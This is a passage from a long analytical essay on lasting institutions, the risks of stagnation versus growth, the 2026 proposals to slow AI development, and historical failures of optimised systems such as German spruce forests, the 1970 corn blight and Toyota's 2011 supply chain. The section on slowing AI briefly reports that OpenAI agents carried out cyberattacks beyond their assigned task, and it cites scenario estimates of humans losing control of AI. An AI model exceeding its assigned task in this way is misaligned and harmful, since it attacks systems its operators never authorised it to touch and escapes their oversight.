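The early rise in risk is stronger evidence of ageing than it may seem, because fragile states tend to fall first, which on its own would lower the average risk among the survivors over time. If the risk rose anyway, many individual states were probably weakening. The early loss of fragile states could also explain the levelling-off, because most of the states left after two centuries would be sturdy.

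*The vulnerability of aging states* notes that the risk of ending levelled off with age, which let some states persist for millennia, and people who think lock-in is possible can cite this. But a state whose risk only stopped rising would still fall far short of lasting a million years, and MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity requires the risk to keep falling.

The long-lived cases may not be examples of fixed values either, since an institution that survives by changing its purpose has not locked in its values. In the University of Exeter's announcement of the study, one of the researchers says that some societies survived crises and lived much longer but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". The British monarchy has similarly lasted for centuries by giving up nearly all its power.

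Changing methods while keeping the purpose, as Finnveden and colleagues propose, again depends on the separation that Hanson doubts.

However, a rigid order could also be well supplied. A jar factory cuts its spare capacity partly because a leaner rival would undercut it. A dominant institution has no rival, so it could keep enormous reserves and avoid the cuts that make factories brittle. But nobody outside the institution would notice if the reserves stopped working. Hanson warns that when external competition weakens, officials have more freedom to entrench themselves and fight one another over spoils.

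### Suppressing change instead of adapting to it

A dominant institution might prevent unforeseen conditions from arising. Hanson's example of software partly supports this. Programs decay largely because people add features and because hardware and customers change, so a program would be much less likely to decay if nobody altered it and its machine never changed. Japan tried something similar when it almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation. The policy held for a while, but the government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no outside power until it met aliens.

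In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that competition survived in the past partly because governments were too weak to replace it, and he fears that a better system of government might succeed. He invented one such system, futarchy, in which people choose measures of success and betting markets select the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy set up to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents might block every rival while cultural drift shrank the population towards extinction. That order would last until the population died out, or longer if AI ran it. Hanson therefore concedes that a competent government could suppress competition, but no state has ever governed by futarchy, so nobody yet knows whether it would govern competently.

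An institution would have to suppress challenges very thoroughly to last. Suppose one serious challenge arises each year and any that gets through destroys the institution. For an even chance of lasting a million years, it could let through only about 7 challenges in 10 million. If it had enough reserves to recover from 999 out of every 1,000 that got through, it could let through about 7 in 10,000. Reserves therefore make up for imperfect control, and an institution that relied on control alone would be extremely brittle.

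Officials who never faced a real challenge might also lose their ability to handle one, much as Holling's steadily grazed pastures lost their drought-resistant grasses. The officials could hold drills, but only for crises that somebody had imagined.

The brittleness argument is strong against an order that has small safety margins or lets its defences decay. It is much weaker against a rich institution that keeps working reserves, rehearses often and faces few surprises. Such an institution could plausibly last for centuries. Over a million years, rare events have far more chances to expose a weakness, so the sceptics' case is stronger when an order is claimed to last longer.

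### Evidence that would favour each side

AI systems that learn for years without a reset would provide the most direct evidence. If their goals stayed the same even when outsiders tried to change them, Hanson's doubt about separable values would look weaker. If their goals drifted, it would matter a lot whether copies drifted separately or together, because majority votes and supervisors can correct only separate drift.

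Even if researchers watched 10,000 systems for ten years and saw no change of goals, they could only be fairly confident that the yearly risk per system was below about 3 in 100,000. That limit is about 40 times the yearly risk that would give an institution an even chance of lasting a million years. The institution could survive many systems failing separately, but researchers would learn little in ten years about a fault that affected every system at once in year 500.

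Political developments would provide evidence sooner. If the leading states and AI developers stayed close in power for decades and newcomers regularly overtook them, that would support Hanson's picture of continuing competition. A lasting lead for one alliance, or a treaty that AI enforced against the wishes of a powerful member, would support Finnveden and colleagues' view.

Historians could test the idea of suppression by comparing institutions with similar resources but different exposure to competition, such as protected monopolies and firms in open markets. If the protected institutions decayed just as fast when their surroundings hardly changed, the cause would probably be internal, and a world government could not avoid decay by keeping everything else fixed.

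## Whether stagnation is a danger or a safeguard

A ruler might halt technological progress to stay in power, but other people call for halts because they fear what the next invention could do. Writers on existential risk disagree about whether stopping would make anyone safer. Some think a society that stops will eventually be destroyed by one of the dangers it already faces. Others think governments will have to hold back a few technologies, whatever they lose by doing so. Still others want to make the rules for a society's decisions permanent but leave the decisions themselves open.

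### The argument that stopping is unsafe

*Why safety is not safe*, a 2009 post by RWallace on the discussion site LessWrong, begins with a story set in 3009. A librarian travels by horse and cart, trying to find out what ended the age when people flew to the moon. Progress has stopped with no sign of a war or plague, and it never restarts. Much later the ageing sun changes the climate, and humanity dies out on the only planet it ever settled. RWallace argues that people react to sudden, violent dangers and barely notice slow ones. The post gives the example of China, whose ocean-going ships were arguably better than Europe's in the fifteenth century, but whose great fleets had vanished by the sixteenth. Europe carried on exploring, but a single global civilisation that stopped might have no outsider to continue in its place.

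The story leaves hundreds of millions of years between the halt and the extinction, a long time for nobody to start again. Readers argued about whether a restart would be possible. One said that the minerals near the surface were already gone, so a collapsed civilisation might never rebuild, and another replied that its ruins would be better ore than anything in the ground. A third pointed out that the dispute depends on how likely stagnation and catastrophe each are, but RWallace gave no estimate of either.

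*Safe Stasis Fallacy* makes a more practical argument, that society keeps changing even if technology doesn't, though people often assume otherwise. Demand for electricity kept growing while campaigners opposed nuclear power, so delaying reactors meant burning more coal, which the campaigners hadn't asked for. Freezing AI at its present level would likewise leave people free to spread disinformation with existing systems, and employers free to automate more work with them. The post calls the choice a "risk-risk tradeoff" and doesn't conclude that stopping is always worse. The coal example is a weaker argument against slowing everything at once, because it concerns opposition to one technology while demand for its product kept rising.

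MacAskill applied the same reasoning to civilisation in *What We Owe the Future*. He compared humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall if she stays still and will be safe only at the top. People already have nuclear weapons and are learning to engineer pathogens. If technological progress stopped now, they would remain exposed to both dangers without the defences that later research might provide.

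If the combined risk of existential catastrophe from these existing dangers stayed at 0.1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 10% over a century, 63% over a thousand years and almost 100% over ten thousand. If progress instead halved the yearly risk every century, the total chance would never exceed about 18%.

The conclusion assumes that progress would lower the risk. If progress doubled the yearly risk every century, the chance of a catastrophe within 300 years would be about 50%, compared with 26% for a society that had stopped progressing. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant during a halt. Governments could reduce it without inventing anything, for example by dismantling warheads. The risk could also rise as more countries learned to build the weapons that a few have now.

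### Growth and total risk

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a mathematical version of the case against stopping. They add up the risk over the whole future:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly risk at that level, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. The chance of never having a catastrophe is exp(−X). A stage with a yearly risk of 1% adds 0.5 to X if it lasts 50 years, but only 0.25 if it lasts 25. A permanent halt keeps the yearly risk fixed above zero, so X grows without limit and a catastrophe becomes certain. The paper gives the example of a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might fall at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and enough repeats of the century would presumably end in disaster.

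A temporary burst of progress makes no difference if the yearly risk never falls towards zero, because a catastrophe is then certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that rising wealth gives a reason to expect a safer future. As people get richer, an extra pound of spending matters less to them and the future they could lose is worth more, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. Risk can then rise and later fall as technology advances, even if every new technology would raise it if nobody acted. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries develop.

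The curve falls fast enough only if safety spending can outpace the danger without making people poorer, and if the value of an extra pound falls by more than half each time a person's consumption doubles. If that value falls more slowly, the best policy in the model still ends in catastrophe.

In their numerical example, the yearly risk is about 0.1% today and peaks at a little under 0.2% in roughly 25 years, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Jumping ten years ahead would raise this chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year halt at today's risk would lower it to a little over 64%, and a thousand-year halt to about 24%. Aschenbrenner warned in an earlier version, which he wrote alone, that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. The loss from a ten-year halt may be substantial to someone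 who thinks the future is immensely valuable, but it is easily outweighed if the halt prevents some other danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the result applies only when all technologies speed up together. If dangerous technologies accelerate while safety measures improve at their own pace, faster progress can reduce the chance of survival to zero. The model with wealth also assumes a planner who sensibly weighs safety against consumption. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the research, one participant objected that even rich states may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. The objection is serious because it challenges the reason for expecting risk to fall, and some of the richest countries in history have built the largest nuclear arsenals.

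A commenter in the discussion *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* raised the case in which risk is low now but would climb to a very high peak before falling. If crossing the peak meant a 1% yearly risk for 50 years, the total risk would be 39.5%. A society that stayed at 0.1% a year would take about 500 years to reach the same total, so people who cared mainly about the next few centuries might sensibly stay at the lower level.

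If people must eventually go through the period of highest risk, waiting helps only if they use the time to make that period safer. Waiting ten years at a risk of 0.1% a year would raise the total risk from 39.5% to 40.1%. If research during those ten years cut the peak risk from 1% to 0.9% a year, the total would fall to 37%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) also consider the risk of developing a technology, as distinct from the risk of having it. A laboratory might create a new virus, for example. A complete halt would remove this kind of risk, while speeding up would leave the total unchanged if each experiment were equally dangerous whenever it took place. Aschenbrenner's earlier article for general readers, *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, claimed that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude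 more cautiously that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive". Their argument is much stronger for dangers that already exist, such as nuclear weapons, than for dangers that will exist only if somebody builds them.

### Technologies that governments might have to restrain

Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) addresses dangers of that second kind. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the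 death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

The default condition has three features. Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve problems that need global cooperation. And people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would cause mass destruction even if doing so badly harmed them.

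Bostrom imagines that physicists have found a way for anyone to make a nuclear bomb from household materials. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, that would be about 8,000 people today, and a police force that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. He therefore considers "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", possibly in place before anyone makes the discovery. In one version, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI passes anything suspicious to human officers. Stronger global governance would do more than surveillance against some other dangerous technologies, such as weapons that would let either side in an arms race win by striking first.

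Bostrom did not claim to know that the hypothesis was true, and he did not recommend stopping all technological development. He thought a general halt was unrealistic and would be so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. This fits his earlier work, which classified permanent stagnation as one. His own proposal has the drawback that Caplan saw in world government, because a police force that can watch everyone could also keep a bad regime in power.

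*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes a similar danger, "recipes for ruin", which are cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen thinks someone will probably discover one if research continues under present institutions. He admits that this forecast rests largely on intuition, and suspects that physicists and chemists find it more plausible than economists do because they know how much potential lies hidden in matter. Whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on existing defences. A pathogen that would kill one population may be harmless to another with immunity, and missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield already exists. This is a reason to develop defences early, but not to stop research in general. If no defence could work, however, Nielsen thinks the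 only protection may be to suppress the branches of science that lead to the recipe.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model a planner deciding whether to build AI systems that could do every economically valuable task better than people. If the planner can't reduce the risk of extinction to zero, not building them may be the better choice. They find that this reverses only if the benefit people get from consumption can grow without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hopeful result requires that benefit to have a limit, since otherwise a rich society would not spend enough on safety. Assuming a limit therefore supports growth that helps a society escape existing dangers, but counts against gambling its survival on more growth.

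### Dynamism and stasis

In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), the American writer Virginia Postrel contrasted dynamism, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", with stasis, "a regulated, engineered world" that values stability and control. She thought this distinction explained the politics of the 1990s better than the one between left and right. Opponents of free trade, for example, included conservatives worried about sovereignty and progressives worried about social justice.

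In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Helen Toner (2025), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, applies the contrast to her own field. She doesn't think AI safety is inherently stasist, but she thinks some of its favourite policies are. Her examples include the surveillance Bostrom describes, the assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be better, and a 2023 push to require licences for training advanced models. She also criticises the habit of planning for a single final "victory" without asking what happens afterwards.

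She expects the objection that dynamism is no use to people who are dead or have lost all their power. She agrees, and says that the definition of dynamism has to include human agency, so she would not call an economy dynamic if AI systems kept inventing things while people had no influence. She adds that preventing a catastrophe by massively concentrating power would also be a failure, since a good future needs room for experiment and mistakes.

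People often ask Toner, who criticises Bostrom's paper, what she would do about a black ball. She answers that humanity is probably doomed if pure black balls exist, but that many dangerous technologies are more likely to be dark grey, with risks that depend on how society handles them. Treating every grey ball as black would impose central control for little benefit. This argument is persuasive for technologies that people can study before they spread. It is less helpful when nobody can tell in advance how dark the ball is, because mistaking a black ball for a grey one could be fatal, and the opposite mistake could create a permanent tyranny.

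Toner says she has no full solution, but she favours transparency, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and early work on defensive technologies. Postrel's own rules for a dynamic society include enduring, enforceable commitments, which help strangers cooperate in much the same way that predictability does.

### Stable procedures with open outcomes

Finnveden and colleagues describe a constitution that only a popular vote could change, which makes it stable against all changes except those it endorses. Ord and MacAskill have proposed something similar for the whole of civilisation, the "long reflection". Once safe from existential catastrophe, humanity would spend a long period, perhaps centuries, working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling distant stars. Science and argument would continue, so this isn't stagnation. But everyone would have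 to hold back from irreversible steps, and Hanson has objected that enforcing this would take something close to a world government.

Somebody also has to decide which changes count as endorsed. Suppose machines guard a constitution that only a free vote can change. If an AI system's campaign changes the minds of 60% of voters, the machines must determine whether it persuaded or manipulated them. If the current leaders control that judgment, they can dismiss any unwelcome result as manipulation. Somebody must also decide who can vote. If digital minds count as citizens, a company could outvote everyone now alive by making nine billion copies of one.

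Splitting the decision between independent bodies would make abuse harder, but it would also make any change harder. If a good reform needs approval from five bodies, and each has an independent 70% chance of approving it, it has only a 17% chance of passing.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. The period could also depend on how much computation had taken place, so they would expire sooner if AI sped everything up. Thomas Jefferson similarly told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. MacAskill thinks expiry dates suit questions that nobody yet knows enough to settle, including what rights AI systems should have and who should own resources in space.

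His practical example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. Negotiations for definitive agreements began after five years, and the new agreements replaced the interim ones after nine.

Other temporary rules have never ended. Robert Peel revived the British income tax in 1842 as a three-year measure. It still expires every April, and Parliament renews it each year because the government needs the money. By the time a rule expires, people have organised their lives around it, and those who benefit from it are often in charge of the renewal. Over a thousand years, a law with a 20-year limit needs 50 renewals. If each has a 90% chance of passing, the law has about a 0.5% chance of lasting the whole period. If each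 has a 99.9% chance, it has a 95% chance. An expiry clause therefore protects people only if renewal has a realistic chance of failing. It is also a poor fit for lasting dangers, since a ban on a homemade bomb could lapse, leaving people exposed to harm, because Parliament was busy with something else that year.

### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to improve its models more slowly, adding that "Progress will still seem fast" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two main reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He wanted outside evaluators working inside each company, agreed standards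 and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination between governments. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it well.

Amodei called for a slower AI race, not for stagnation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes him as saying that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. However, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

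Amodei published a second part on 30 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles it proposes for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei also rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, but he would resume research slowly if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

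A delay of a year or two is very different from the halts that Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn about. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, two extra years add about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Even a small improvement in the safety of advanced AI would outweigh that. The more serious drawbacks are lost benefits and the chance that a less careful rival takes the lead. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and delaying medical research could leave other people in the same position.

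*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) analyses what a developer could do with the time a pause provides. It separates the danger of each month a model exists from the danger of each step to a stronger model. A pause stops only the steps, so existing models remain dangerous until safety research catches up. But a pause need not set progress back permanently, because computing power keeps growing. If it quadruples in a year, a company that waits a year can follow its original research schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety research.

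Most of the numbers in Gan's scenario are judgments by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. A rival could catch up in about a year, so development may take at most 30 months. To keep the monthly risk below about 1%, safety research has to cut the danger of the final model by a factor of 57, which would take about 17 months with every computer working on it. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan could meet both limits.

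One plan that does meet them, if safety research is somewhat more productive, leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about this. A short delay may be enough if a year of research greatly reduces the risk, but even several years may not be if the reduction is small.

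A short delay could still turn into a long one. So far, competition has worked against long delays. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI paused training on its most capable model for a little over two weeks, then released it to a limited set of users. Forethought describes the problem between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, since each gains by speeding up while the other goes slowly. Cooperation is easier if each can see what the other is doing and respond. Under an enforceable treaty, no country could end a slowdown alone, which would make the slowdown both more effective and easier to prolong. A treaty with a fixed expiry date might lapse before researchers had made AI safe, but one that lasted until inspectors were satisfied might never end, since nobody can prove that a system will behave well in every future situation.

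## What happened to optimised systems when conditions changed

So far, the argument that optimisation reduces adaptability has rested mostly on models, such as the post office queue and March's imaginary organisation. German foresters, American seed companies, makers of paint and film, and Toyota all optimised real systems that later faced conditions they hadn't planned for, and researchers have recorded what happened to each.

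### German scientific forestry

In the late eighteenth century, German officials wanted a steady timber harvest from forests whose trees a clerk could count, an example of the legibility that Scott described. Foresters cleared mixed natural woodland and planted plots of same-aged trees in rows, each plot with a single species, often Norway spruce or Scots pine. If the trees needed 100 years to mature, the ideal forest had 100 plots planted a year apart. Foresters could then cut and replant the oldest plot each year and harvest the same amount of wood indefinitely.

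The first planted generation grew very well, and foresters in other countries copied the method. *How central planning ruined forests* (Free Market Alternative, 2025) quotes Scott's account of what followed from a review of one of his later books. In that account, the forests began to wither after a few decades. The planners had neglected the web of species and processes that kept the soil fertile. Scott took his figures from the German forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote in 1968 that the damage took about a century to show clearly, so the people who planted the first spruce would have died before anyone could learn from the result. Plochmann also wrote that two or three generations of pure spruce cut production by 20 to 30%.

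Uniformity may not explain all of this loss. Villagers had grazed animals in the old woods for centuries and raked up fallen leaves for bedding, which took nutrients out of the soil, so foresters planted many of their conifers on ground that was already poor. Spruce also did not keep declining everywhere. Hans Pretzsch and colleagues (2014), in *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, found that stands of spruce and beech were adding wood 10 to 30% faster than in 1960, probably because of longer growing seasons and nitrogen from polluted air. The extra nitrogen could have hidden some damage to the soil, but the finding is evidence against the simple claim that planted spruce exhausts the land.

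The recent dieback is clearer evidence of brittleness. Science's *Forest Fight* describes a couple who bought nearly 500 hectares of forest in eastern Germany in 2002 and planned to sell the neatly arranged spruce. A storm felled many of the trees in January 2018. Three years of record drought then weakened the rest, and bark beetles spread from the fallen trunks to the living trees. Within four years, brambles covered a once green and shady hillside. Spruce was already a risky choice there because it belongs to colder places. After the last ice age, spruce and pine forests retreated to northern Scandinavia and mostly broadleaved woodland grew further south, according to Oosthoek and Hölzl's *Managing Northern Europe's Forests*. But the drought also killed many beech trees, so a natural mixture would have suffered too.

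Replacing the monocultures is slow. Knocke (2025), in *Hope for the best, expect the worst*, simulated the future of Scots pine forests in northern Germany and found that 40% of the monocultures remained and timber yields declined. Disasters that flattened whole stands sped up replacement by as much as 10%, while scattered tree deaths might slow it. Foresters have known about the problem since at least 1886, when Karl Gayer, a professor of forestry in Munich, published a book in favour of mixed forests. An owner who agreed with him still had to wait decades for the existing trees to mature, or cut them early and lose money.

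### The 1970 corn blight

American seed companies took a similar risk with uniformity, but with a crop that farmers replace every year. To produce hybrid maize seed, a company plants two inbred lines side by side and makes sure that one (the male line) pollinates the other (the female line). Maize carries its male flowers in a tassel, so workers used to pull the tassels off every plant in the female line. In the 1940s, breeders found maize in Texas that produced no working pollen. The trait was in the cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside its nucleus, which a plant inherits only from its mother. Once breeders had put Texas cytoplasm into the female lines, companies no longer needed workers to remove the tassels. A gene from the male line could restore fertility in the seed they sold, so the farmer's crop still produced grain.

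Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85 to 90% of the maize grown in 1970 had Texas cytoplasm. Few farmers could have noticed this, because they were buying many different brands. According to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, the Illinois plant pathologist Art Hooker wrote a warning that spring. He acknowledged that companies used many inbred lines and that their hybrids varied genetically. But this variation was in the nucleus, and nearly every plant had the same cytoplasm.

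There had been earlier signs of danger. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) reports that scientists in the Philippines had discovered the dangerous form of the fungus in 1961. *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025) describes an experiment on another leaf disease, in which two researchers planted pairs of inbred lines that were identical except for their cytoplasm. Only the plants with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible.

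Southern corn leaf blight had been a minor disease in the United States until a new race of the fungus began to attack corn with Texas cytoplasm. It spread through Florida and neighbouring states in the first half of 1970, then damp winds carried its spores north, and it reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August. The estimated yield fell by about 14%, from 83.1 bushels an acre in July to 71.7 in December. Bauer attributes some of this fall to drought. Bruns puts the loss from the epidemic at 15% of the crop, or $1 billion, and AgWeb puts it at 25%.

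The blight's effect was severe in one part of the country but moderate nationally. A map of county yields in Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) shows harvests far below normal in the south-east, but normal or good in the north and west of the Corn Belt. In a companion post, *Blight is right* (2012), an Illinois specialist in maize yields says he is fairly sure the blight caused the national decline, but that its effect is hard to separate from the weather's. Other years had worse losses, according to the post.

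Recovery was fast. Plant pathologists had identified the cause and a likely remedy by late summer, while the disease was still spreading (Pataky, 2020). Companies could go back to normal cytoplasm and remove the tassels by hand, but they needed large amounts of seed to do so. According to an advertisement in Lancaster Farming (1971), one supplier, Agway, grew normal stock over the winter in Florida, Jamaica and Hawaii, and its contract growers planted that harvest in the spring.

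The fungus survived the winter, but in 1971 American farmers had the highest maize yields on record. Bauer attributes this mostly to cool, dry weather in July and August. Poneleit and Evans (1971), in *Kentucky Hybrid Corn Performance Test*, credit resistant seed for the improvement in their state, where plants that still had Texas cytoplasm were severely damaged. Both explanations could be right, because more of the resistant seed went to places that the blight had hit hard. By 1972 the new seed was generally available, and Pataky reports that the average yield was 10% above the previous record.

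The speed of the recovery depended on the normal-cytoplasm plants that breeders still had. One season of multiplying them was enough to change much of the crop, but the companies had to return to hand labour. Gracen and Grogan (1974), in *Diversity and Suitability for Hybrid Production*, soon proposed going back to male-sterile plants, using other sources of sterility that resisted the fungus.

Writers still disagree about whether the industry made a mistake. Bruns blames over-reliance on one cytoplasm, while *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* calls the epidemic an unlucky and unusual result of a useful invention. *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* describes the political lessons others drew. Some blamed corporate control of breeding, and others praised the public research system for its quick response.

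Suppose each maize cytoplasm has a 2% chance every year of being hit by a disease that cuts its yield by a sixth. If the whole crop shares one cytoplasm, the country loses a sixth of its maize about once in fifty years. If ten cytoplasms share the land equally and their risks are independent, disease strikes in 18% of years but usually destroys less than 2% of the crop. The average loss is the same in both cases. Diversity is worth paying for if one large loss does more harm than ten small ones, as it would if food ran short. Diversity may also reduce the average loss, since a fungus spreads more slowly when it can't infect neighbouring plants. So the industry could have been unlucky in 1970 and still have taken too large a risk.

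### Process management in paint and photography

March predicted a less visible problem, that organisations which keep refining what they do will search less for anything new. Mary Benner and Michael Tushman tested this in *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002). Process management means writing down how a firm does its work, making everyone follow the procedure, and improving it step by step. Firms adopt it to reduce errors and delays by removing variation. Benner and Tushman suspected that this would also make managers choose inventions that suited existing procedures.

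The study followed firms in the paint and photography industries over 20 years. It measured process management by counting certifications under ISO 9000, an international standard for quality management. It measured innovation by patents, and classified each patent by the earlier patents it cited. A patent counted as exploitative if most of its citations were to patents the firm had owned or cited before, and as exploratory if most were new to the firm.

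In both industries, firms with more process management produced more exploitative patents, both in number and as a share of their total. Benner and Tushman concluded that exploitation crowds out exploration. But a larger share alone doesn't prove this. If a firm goes from 60 exploitative and 40 exploratory patents to 90 and 40, the exploitative share rises from 60% to 69% even though the firm explores as much as before. The association also doesn't show which came first. Managers who had already decided to concentrate on existing products might have been more inclined to seek certification.

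Photography was a harder test because digital cameras replaced film. In *Dynamic or static capabilities?*, Benner examined the new products firms released during a decade of this change. Firms with more process management responded less to the new technology. This is stronger evidence of lost adaptability than the patent counts because it covers what firms did when their market changed. It doesn't show how much money they lost or how long they took to recover, and some never did. Kodak had explored the new technology, and one of its engineers built a digital camera in 1975, but the firm failed to use what it found and filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

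In *Exploitation, exploration, and process management*, Benner and Tushman (2003) argued that process management helps in stable conditions but is "fundamentally inconsistent with all but incremental innovation and change". They recommended that firms keep using it but run exploratory work in separate units with looser rules. Exploratory work also makes commercial sense, according to Knowledge at Wharton, because good procedures give a firm little lasting advantage once competitors have copied them. It reports that General Electric, the best-known champion of one process management method, was by then looking for growth in exploratory innovation.

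### Toyota after the 2011 earthquake

Toyota is the strongest evidence that lean systems can adapt. Its factories kept very little stock and received parts just before they needed them. It worked with a small group of long-term suppliers to design many parts specifically for its cars. These practices removed warehouses, spare suppliers and the unneeded features of general-purpose parts.

Two earlier shocks seemed to show that Toyota's supply system was robust. In 1997 a fire destroyed a plant that made 80 to 90% of several of Toyota's brake components. Matsuo (2015), in *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism*, reports that Toyota stopped 22 of its 30 assembly lines for three days but resumed normal operations within six days, because other suppliers quickly learned to make the parts. Toyota then decided to stay with a single supplier. In 2007 an earthquake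 hit a piston-ring maker, and Toyota's plants again stopped for only three days.

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 11 March 2011 did little damage to most of Toyota's own assembly plants, but all its plants in Japan closed for two weeks for lack of parts. Matsuo compares the number of cars each company built in Japan with the same month a year earlier:

| 2011 | Toyota | Nissan | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
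| March | −62.7% | −52.4% | −62.9% |
| April | −78.4% | −48.7% | −81.0% |
| May | −54.4% | +0.8% | −53.4% |
| June | −15.9% | +1.9% | −50.6% |
| July | −12.5% | +15.3% | −18.5% |
| August | +11.9% | −2.5% | −17.2% |

In April 2011, after the tsunami, Toyota expected production to return to normal in November or December. Claims Journal's *Toyota's Car Production Back at Pre-Tsunami Levels* (2011) reports that Toyota's worldwide output had recovered by September. The company had feared losing 2 million vehicles, but Tech Wire Asia's *Japan Automakers are Back, a Year After Disaster* puts the final loss at 370,000, or about 5% of a year's sales.

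The delay came largely from a weakness that Toyota thought it had dealt with. It had cut its dependence on Denso, its main supplier of electronic control systems, from 74% in 1992 to 43.6% in 2007. After the earthquake, Toyota learned that Denso and its competitors all bought the same microcontrollers, the small chips that run a car's electronics, from Renesas's Naka plant, which made a fifth of the world's supply for cars. Toyota generally had records only of its direct suppliers and the firms that supplied them. It needed a week just to list 500 parts that would be hard to get.

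Other suppliers could not take over the work as they had in 1997. Carmakers wanted fewer than about one faulty chip in a million, compared with about 200 in a million for consumer electronics. They certified individual production lines and had written software for particular chips. Even Renesas's own factories had different machines and methods, because they had come from three separate companies. So the company had to repair Naka, where walls and ceilings had collapsed, and it expected this to take six months. Carmakers, electronics firms, builders and others sent as many as 2,500 people a day to help, and the plant restarted production after three months.

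A lean system can therefore recover quickly, provided it can draw on spare capacity elsewhere. Toyota kept few spare parts, but its partners had engineers they could lend for a few months. This worked in a disaster that left most of those partners unharmed, but it might have failed if every firm had needed its own engineers. The engineers also restored the old arrangement, which is closer to Holling's engineering resilience than to adaptation.

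Toyota made its larger changes afterwards. It built a database of suppliers further up the chain, and Just Auto's *Toyota working on quake proof supply chain* reports that it aimed to be able to recover within two weeks of the next big earthquake and expected the work to take about five years. Renesas urged customers to hold 3.5 to 4.5 months' stock of chips and promised to look for second sites that could make them. Extra stock can be cheap. If a car contains 50 chips at an assumed $3 each and storing stock costs 10% of its value a year, a four-month reserve adds about $5 per car.

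Common parts would help even more, since another factory could make them. But Matsuo warns that standardisation conflicts with Toyota's practice of getting good parts by letting suppliers keep improving their own designs. The economist Takahiro Fujimoto prefers to keep the specialised parts and make their designs portable, so that another plant can start production quickly. This avoids paying for idle machines, though it would have been difficult with chips that only one factory had the equipment and certification to make.

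These changes have had mixed results. Toyota's first database left out suppliers in Thailand, and the company had trouble with about 100 parts when floods hit the country in October 2011. After later earthquakes in Japan, IHS Automotive reported that carmakers had shut down again for lack of components, despite their databases. But ten years after the disaster, TerraDaily reported that experts credited Toyota's review of its suppliers with helping it react faster in a crisis.

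### How far the cases generalise

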